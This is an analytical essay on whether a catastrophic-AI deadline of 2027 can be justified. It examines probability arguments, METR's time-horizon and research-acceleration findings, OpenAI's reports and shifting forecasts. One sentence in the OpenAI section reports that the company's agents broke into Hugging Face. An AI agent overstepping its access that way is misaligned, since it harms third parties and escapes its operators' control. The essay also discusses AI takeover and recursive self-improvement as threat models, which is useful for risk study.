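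*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that listing many routes to an outcome can overstate its probability as badly as listing many required stages can understate it. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance of at least one. If the true figure for each route is 2 percent, the chance is 18 percent.

Yudkowsky's objections are a strong reason not to use a chain of steps to show that the risk from AI is tiny, but they give much less support to someone who claims to be certain of the year. The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains that a combination of events is never more likely than any one of its parts. So someone who is 95 percent sure of the whole chain must be at least 95 percent sure of every step. A critic can show that this confidence is unjustified by finding one step that deserves less, without multiplying any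 probabilities. The speed of recursive self-improvement seems to be such a step.

Another objection is that hostile AI isn't the only route to catastrophe. Alexander thinks that if the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, there is a 30 percent chance that something else permanently ruins its prospects, such as an abhorrent regime in control of the AI, or an engineered disease or nuclear war along the way. Applying this to the remaining 80 percent raises his total from 20 to 44 percent, so more than half of the danger he estimates comes from these other routes. But the risk of an abhorrent regime is no reason to think that the end of 2027 is the last chance to prevent one. Extra routes make a catastrophe more likely, but they support the year only if they have the same deadline.

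A defender of the date might also say that one of the steps is unnecessary, because AI well short of superintelligence could bring down civilisation. She may be right, but going from five steps to four, at 90 percent each, only raises the probability from 59 to 66 percent, which is still far from certainty. Or she might say that her 99 percent estimates are extreme because the evidence is overwhelming. That would answer the arithmetic, but she would need to produce the evidence for each step.

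### The two halves of a deadline

"Pause by the end of 2027" suggests both that a pause before that date would be in time and that a pause after it would be too late. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

To show that there is still time, one would need to know that every existing system can still be withdrawn, and that governments could agree on a pause and enforce it within the months remaining. Strong evidence that AI is advancing quickly suggests, if anything, that the last chance may already have passed.

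Someone who claims that a pause after 2027 would be too late would need to identify something irreversible that happens around the end of that year. Alexander describes one candidate when he explains why he prefers a slowdown to a complete stop. He thinks better technology and algorithms will eventually make it too easy for small groups outside American and Chinese control to race ahead. After that, a pause between governments might achieve little. But he doesn't say when this will happen.

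Anyone who calls 2027 the last year in which a pause could work is therefore claiming that the last effective moment falls inside that year. How likely this is depends on the spread of her forecast, which is measured by its standard deviation. The table assumes a bell-shaped forecast centred on the middle of 2027, with about two thirds of the probability within one standard deviation of the centre.

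| Standard deviation | Too late before 2027 begins | Last chance falls in 2027 | Still time after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| 2 years | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 year | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 3 months | 2% | 95% | 2% |

A standard deviation of one year would be remarkably precise for this subject. The forecaster would be giving a two-thirds chance that the moment falls between the middle of 2026 and the middle of 2028, and she would still expect to be wrong about the year more often than right. To be 95 percent sure of the year, she would need a standard deviation of about three months, and a single delayed training run could make her forecast wrong by that much.

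The probability that a forecast's date falls within a given year is highest when the forecast is centred on the middle of that year. If it is centred on 31 December 2027, half of the probability falls in 2028 or later, no matter how narrow the curve is.

Real forecasts are much more spread out than this. The middle half of Alexander's probability for AGI runs from 2027 to 2045, and a bell curve that wide gives its central year a probability of about 3 percent. His forecast is lopsided, so his most likely year would get somewhat more. The point of no return is even harder to date, because the gap between it and AGI is also uncertain. If the date of AGI and the length of the gap were independent, and each had a standard deviation of one year, the combined standard deviation would be 1.4 years, and the chance of naming the right year would fall from 38 to 28 percent.

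### Evidence about a different event

A speaker can have good evidence for the date of one milestone and mistakenly apply it to another. This is event substitution, and it is easy to miss when both milestones have the same name.

In January 2026, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause, argued that the deadline for preventing catastrophe should be the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and that this date was 2026 (Colbourn, 2026, *AI Risk timelines*). He based the date on a page of combined forecasts whose 80 percent range began in 2027, which left about a 10 percent chance of an earlier arrival. A commenter called fergusq asked what event the 10 percent referred to, which is a separate question from whether 10 percent is enough to act on.

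The forecasts included a question about "weak AGI" on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. To count, a single system must do four things:

- pass a fairly lenient Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- match people on the Winograd schemas, a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- score at the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam;
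- learn to complete the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

fergusq pointed out that these tasks, apart from the Turing test, are narrow and harmless, so a system that can do them is not necessarily dangerous.

Colbourn agreed that his post had left out a step. He added that such a system could automate AI research, which would lead to a lethal superintelligence. He also argued that any single system able to do four such different things would be general enough to do most other work. fergusq replied that someone could train an existing model on just those four tasks, and it would meet the conditions without being any better at research. Colbourn accepted this too, but noted that nobody seemed to be doing it.

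I̶n̶ the narrow dispute, fergusq is right.

The forecasters had predicted success on four tests, but Colbourn's conclusion required a forecast about automated research. fergusq also noticed that some forecasters may have interpreted "weak AGI" more loosely than the written conditions allow. If so, their combined figure mixes forecasts of different events.

But Colbourn saw why people keep making this substitution. The ability that matters most is doing AI research as well as the best people at the leading companies. A forecasting question about that ability might not be resolved until after the point of no return, so people who want a warning in time have to rely on some earlier sign.

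fergusq suggested forecasting automated research directly, while conceding that the question would be hard to write. Metaculus has one about AI that can build other AI, which requires a system able to produce a program that can in turn write speech-transcription software from scratch. Some commenters think AI can do this already, since any modern coding model can write a standard training script. Building a known kind of system to order is a different skill from inventing a better kind, and only the second would drive recursive self-improvement. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" that Lifland and colleagues forecast is closer to what fergusq wanted, because its definition is about replacing human researchers. It still leaves control, collapse and the last chance to pause without any evidence.

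### Can anyone be certain that it will not happen?

Confident denials deserve the same scrutiny. Two days after Coxon resigned, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Coxon's appearance with the television presenter Anderson Cooper. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers they don't need to worry about extinction by 2030. He has also warned that AI will cost human lives and that letting the companies regulate themselves is not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

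Marcus has a much easier case to make than someone who asserts the date. The warning comes true only if every step happens, so he is right if any one step fails. If each of five steps had a 50 percent chance, all five would happen about 3 percent of the time, so he could be 97 percent sure of his denial without a firm opinion on any single step. He is also denying that every human being will die within about four years, which is a more extreme outcome than collapse.

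His best argument is that even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the annihilation of the human species. He has never seen anyone do this with sophistication. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon, and he says they are not yet superintelligent, though they presumably will be eventually. He thinks the people who issue these warnings underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

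This is a fair complaint about a step that many warnings pass over quickly. But the lack of a convincing story is only weak evidence that it can't happen. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. The 3 percent above is also open to all of Yudkowsky's objections, since the steps are not independent and there may be other routes.

Marcus's reassurance also requires more certainty than his headline. If Hubinger's own estimate is only a little over 10 percent, he could accept the headline as a prediction, because he would expect humanity to survive. But telling people they needn't worry is justified only if the chance is close to zero, so Marcus has to be nearly certain that at least one step will fail in time.

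Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is more careful. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he says he "can't say categorically absolutely not", but puts extinction by AI in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is strange, because companies are trying to build superintelligence and nobody is trying to bring aliens here.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz doubts that the numbers mean much. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), whose headline combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's percentage, quotes her as writing that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other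 experts produced an estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction by the end of this century. Event substitution explains some of that gap, since the two groups were estimating different outcomes over different periods, but probably not all of it. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer, but if people are clueless, that is a reason to distrust very low estimates as well as very high ones.

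Alexander makes the best case against confident denial in an open letter to Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated. According to a summary of his position by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker believes that stories of AI doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents more seriously, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

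Alexander quotes another of Pinker's arguments, which has more to do with timing. Pinker says an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Experiments take time no matter who designs them. If superintelligence needs many slow experiments to improve itself or build weapons, a catastrophe within a year or two of its arrival becomes less likely.

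Alexander replies that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, in the ordinary sense of the word. In 2022 he and Pinker disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected them to, and GPT-4 did. He also cites research in which a single general factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in AI benchmark scores, so abilities seem to rise largely together. AI's abilities may stay uneven for a while, but if they keep improving, even the weakest should eventually overtake people's. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees "no compelling argument" that it will do so just below human level.

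This is a strong reply to anyone who is sure that AI will never surpass people. It is weaker against Marcus, who expects superintelligence eventually and denies only that it will arrive and kill everyone by 2030. The lack of a known ceiling doesn't show how fast AI will improve, and Alexander himself doesn't give AGI even odds of arriving until 2034.

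## What do measurements of AI progress say about the date?

Researchers can measure roughly how fast AI is improving, but not how much more it must improve before a catastrophe becomes possible. METR produced the two measurements people cite most often when arguing about dates: a chart of time horizons and an investigation of Anthropic.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original set. The easiest were 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

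Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR therefore fits the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from almost certain success on short tasks to almost certain failure on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50 percent chance of success, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*.

A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. The figure applies only to the kind of task METR tested. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus doubts that such a model could watch a two-hour film nobody has seen and discuss the plot sensibly.

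The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Marcus calls 50 percent a low bar and notes that there are no figures for 95 or 99 percent.

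To find where the curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. In early 2026 it began to run out of tasks that were too hard. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's 12-hour estimate of its horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate is very noisy. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours would both solve nearly everything in the set, so luck on a handful of long tasks could decide which appeared to be ahead.

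### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR then made its set of tasks harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Nikola Jurkovic was one of the contributors, and his letter to his family followed six days later.

The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially. The longer tasks allow METR to measure more capable models, but it had to estimate how long people would need for the longest ones, which makes the scale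 less certain.

The models did much worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for a task like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Extrapolating from the chart therefore mainly forecasts progress on work that a computer can check.

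### An illustrative extrapolation

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts at 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and uses three doubling times that METR published in January 2026: 89 days based on models released since 2024, 131 days based on those since 2023, and 196 days based on the whole series since 2019. The targets are a working month of 167 hours, about 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours, about seven doublings away.

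| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

All three doubling times come from one chart. The first date shifts by a year and the second by two years, depending on how much of the chart is used.

The starting value is uncertain too. If the true horizon in March was 55 hours, every date is earlier by about 1.8 doublings, which is five months at the fastest rate and almost a year at the slowest. If it was 8.5 hours, every date is later by 0.9 doublings, or between three and six months. Combining these extremes with the three rates gives a range from August 2026, which has already passed, to July 2028 for the working month, and from June 2027 to June 2030 for the working year.

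Requiring 80 percent success would make the dates in the table six to 13 months later. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, and starting from there adds two doublings.

These ranges still don't account for a change in the trend itself. Growth can look exponential until it levels off or accelerates.

The largest problem is that anyone who reads a deadline off the chart has to choose a task length to treat as dangerous, and no length is known to mean danger. Choosing a working year instead of a working month moves the date by 10 to 23 months, and there is no reason to choose either except that people are used to thinking in months and years. An AI that completes year-long software projects half the time might be safely under control, or might lack the judgement to direct research. Another might become dangerous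 with a much shorter horizon because it is unusually good at breaking into computers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The investigation of Anthropic measured something closer to recursive self-improvement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff looked at whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They used internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

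METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence that outsiders can see is a series of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's 95 percent confidence interval for that figure as 1.5 to 2.8.

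METR's overall judgement is wider, allowing for a true speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. A confidence interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the line. METR raises two possibilities that it does not cover, namely that the index measures the wrong thing and that the earlier period was unusually slow. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

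METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Without them, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The philosopher Toby Ord still partly reads the data this way. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, Ord puts the speed-up at about 1.4.

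METR's own figure also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers, but for a different reason. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders even if the frontier isn't advancing any faster. METR also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did.

The speed-up is easier to establish than AI's share of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace without that help would be about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs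 explain much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR, since a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff without its training runs growing any faster, but it is a reason to treat the 80 percent estimate with caution.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the reasons for the 80 percent are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Rodriguez reports that this evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That should carry some weight, since METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but outsiders still have to take it on trust.

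In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) had earlier objected to the company's survey because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Experiments have also become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower in early 2025, but when it ran a new trial later that year, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit.

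Anthropic set a threshold that it would reach once its progress was twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much, if AI was plausibly the cause. In August it reported that it had not reached this threshold. Using private data, METR calculated that progress was 1.97 times the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low. So even an agreed warning level for the speed of research does not establish when a catastrophe would occur.

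Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he defends the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", which does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic accepts in the latest document for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

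### What OpenAI found in its own data

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, is the second of two reports with that title on how AI is changing the company's research. OpenAI's agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, with tools such as a code editor. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

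These are large gains in seven months, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This could bias the result in either direction. Progress looks faster than it is if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more suitable work, and slower if they come to trust agents and give them harder work.

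OpenAI reportedly found only a small increase in the pace of AI progress on an index much like Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 1.17 times Epoch's, while the comparable ratio for Anthropic is 1.9.

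Much of this gap may come from the choice of baseline. METR compared Anthropic's progress after October 2025 with its progress before then. The figure for OpenAI instead uses an industry-wide trend that began in late 2024 and may include most of the period since August 2025. If the rate of progress doubled halfway through a period, the second half would be only a third faster than the average for the whole period, because that average includes the faster half. So 1.17 probably understates any acceleration at OpenAI, though correcting for this alone is unlikely to raise it to 1.9.

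The difference could have other causes. OpenAI was at or near the frontier throughout, so it had less catching up to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) mentions that OpenAI also paused some reinforcement-learning work after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The two companies' indexes may differ in the tests and the unreleased models they include. AI may also be helping more at Anthropic. To separate these explanations, both companies would have to calculate the same index over the same dates, which they haven't done publicly.

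### What lies between faster progress and a catastrophe?

Even if METR's figure is right and Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, several gaps would remain between that and AI that does research without people.

On research judgement, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people, according to Infobae. This is a small shift over about two months. One researcher said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

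Even when someone else supplies the idea, the agents do much better at some tasks than others. They succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

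Work inside the companies is also much harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long. METR and others had expected part of this gap, because METR measures how long tasks take programmers with general skills, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Naam estimates that the rest comes from the messiness of real work.

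The choice of starting measurement can greatly change the projected date. If agents' 80 percent time horizon is 16 minutes in October 2026, METR's three doubling times would bring it to a working month between January 2029 and October 2031. Starting from the benchmark figure of four hours in March 2026, the same calculation gives July 2027 to February 2029. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If so, even the later range is too early. But nobody has shown that AI must handle month-long tasks at 80 percent success before it can greatly accelerate research. AI may be able to do that by attempting many short tasks and discarding the failures.

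METR has directly tested whether AI can improve the training of AI, though newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. The test was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR let six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that survived checking. METR estimates, very roughly, that people would need $2,500 for each percent, so they could make training about 4 percent faster on the same budget.

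Computing power and tasks that resist automation may also limit progress. If AI made four fifths of research work instantaneous and people did the last fifth at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. METR looked for shortages of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that could prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a serious one. It isn't confident in this finding, because its assessment changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

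### Does the feedback sustain itself?

The date depends more on whether the speed-up will cause further speed-ups than on its present size. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's result how much AI must be helping the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how effectively the algorithms use that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate while the pace of overall progress doubles, better algorithms must account for the whole increase. If algorithms used to contribute half of all progress, they must now be improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

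Better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, so output grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling output takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for today is therefore about ten times, close to the 12 times that employees reported.

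The match is less impressive than it looks, because METR gave those self-reports little weight and Cotra calls her number very uncertain. It also depends on METR's doubling being real and almost entirely due to AI. If the true speed-up is 1.4, the same reasoning gives a much smaller number.

If she is right, though, AI is already supplying most of the effective research work at Anthropic, and better models will supply more. The subtitle of her post says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic recently made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. How long the next six years' worth would take depends on whether the acceleration compounds.

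- If the pace stays at double the old one, 36 months.
- If each two years' worth takes 10 percent less time than the one before, about 29 months.
- If each two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, ten and a half months.

In the last case, the intervals shrink so quickly that unlimited progress would in theory fit into a single year. That can't happen, but the shrinking intervals explain how a modest-looking change in one year's data can lead to such a short forecast.

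METR's data can't yet distinguish these cases. Scores began rising faster around October 2025, but after a single change the pace could stay at its new level, keep rising, or fall back as the easy ideas run out. METR thinks the speed-up may itself be increasing, and it can't rule out much faster progress within six months. The best evidence of a rising pace would be several successive models, each arriving sooner than the last for the same gain in ability, but by the time outsiders had seen enough of them to be sure, there might be little time left to respond.

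### Alarm without a year

The measurements give good reason for alarm. METR's result is harder to dismiss because its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Neither had Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli also tried to cast doubt on the result using public data, but ended up convinced by it.

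The evidence also reached the public late. The models that raised METR's estimate were unreleased, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration. If a company can pass its own warning threshold months before anyone outside knows, governments shouldn't wait for a clear public signal. A faster pace also leaves less time to test each model before the company uses it to build the next.

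None of this requires knowing the year, and METR's range is much too wide to determine it. Suppose some dangerous ability was four years away at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace it would be 2.1 years away, but it could be anywhere from 3.1 years away at 1.3 times the pace to 1.3 years away at three times. That range of almost two years doesn't account for further changes in pace or for error in the four-year estimate, which is the least certain number in the calculation. The calculation also doesn't address whether people could control such an AI or when a pause would come too late.

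The companies can also change the pace. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks later than planned, in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and so cannot check the delay. If the delay is real, it is almost half as long as METR's shortest doubling time.

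## How far do forecasters agree, and how have their dates moved?

Forecasters who have seen the same measurements disagree by decades about when AI will match people, and some have moved their own dates by years within a few months. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its revisions in unusual detail, so its record is useful for seeing why forecasters change their dates.

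### One team's revisions

When the team published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its members' median dates were already later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a company's whole programming staff, was 2030. The title year was closer to the single year most of them thought most likely.

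The team has since changed the milestone it forecasts. An Automated Coder replaces a company's programmers, a Superhuman AI Researcher replaces its researchers as well, and a superintelligence is far more capable than either.

| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early to mid-2032 (Lifland) |
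| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 (the team's model) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all of them) |

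In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had never properly settled whether they were forecasting the real world, where governments may slow AI down, or a world where AI advances as fast as the technology allows. Since August all their dates have assumed the second, which may also explain a little of the movement towards earlier dates.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its model's date for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it had repaired the model. The old version assumed, without anyone on the team noticing, that improvements to AI software don't get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help researchers before it could replace programmers. Correcting the treatment of AI's help added about two years. Revised parameter estimates, slower projected growth in computing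 power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each added about a year. The team said these repairs changed its views more than any new evidence about AI did.

Press coverage described the revision differently. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributed the delay to electricity shortages, slow data-centre construction and a limited supply of chips. Those factors could explain perhaps one or two of the five years. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the revision as a delay to "AI doom", although the new forecast gave no date for that, as the article mentions further down.

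Three months later the dates moved earlier again, this time because of evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody can measure that requirement in advance. At a doubling time of four months, cutting it to a third makes the date about six months earlier.

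By August the team had two more ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20, and that the part due to AI (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so this simple version gives May 2028.

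The inputs are uncertain, and the date is sensitive to them. If the part due to AI doubles every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date is November 2027. If uplift in August was only 1.2, the highest figure from a METR trial that probably understated uplift, the date is May 2029.

People can also use the same model and reach very different forecasts. Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

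### How the team got back to 2027

The team published its new dates five days after METR's report on Anthropic. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration METR had found to AI and calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. On this one measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the team had compared many of the scenario's predictions with events and judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

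Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | the productivity gain that employees report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
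| Automation levels | AI takes over Anthropic's research tasks at the rate on the company's own graph | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings a bigger gain than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | better software alone can keep progress accelerating | sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | the existing model, restricted to runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

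The team's ordinary model simulates many possible futures, each with different guesses for quantities that nobody has measured well. For the filtered model, the team kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. The median date at which these reached the milestone was only three months after the post was published.

That date changes easily. It moved later when the team added one more rough estimate, requiring the simulations to also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the surviving runs had been accelerating even faster between May and November.

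Six methods agree on 2027 or 2028, but nearly all of them use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six separate measurements would be, and they could all be wrong if Anthropic was merely catching up with its rivals.

### What does a surprise of that size show?

In August the team said its dates were nearly unchanged but that it felt "somewhat more confident", partly because its three methods gave similar answers. METR then produced an estimate that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a less than 4 percent chance.

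A surprise like this should reduce trust in the model. Suppose a reader in August was 80 percent sure the model was roughly right, and thought a speed-up of 1.7 had a 30 percent chance if the model was wrong. If she takes METR's estimate at face value, she should now be no more than about 35 percent sure the model is roughly right.

She then has less reason to believe the later dates the model produced in August. She also has less reason to believe February 2027, which came from the same model with the ill-fitting runs removed. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

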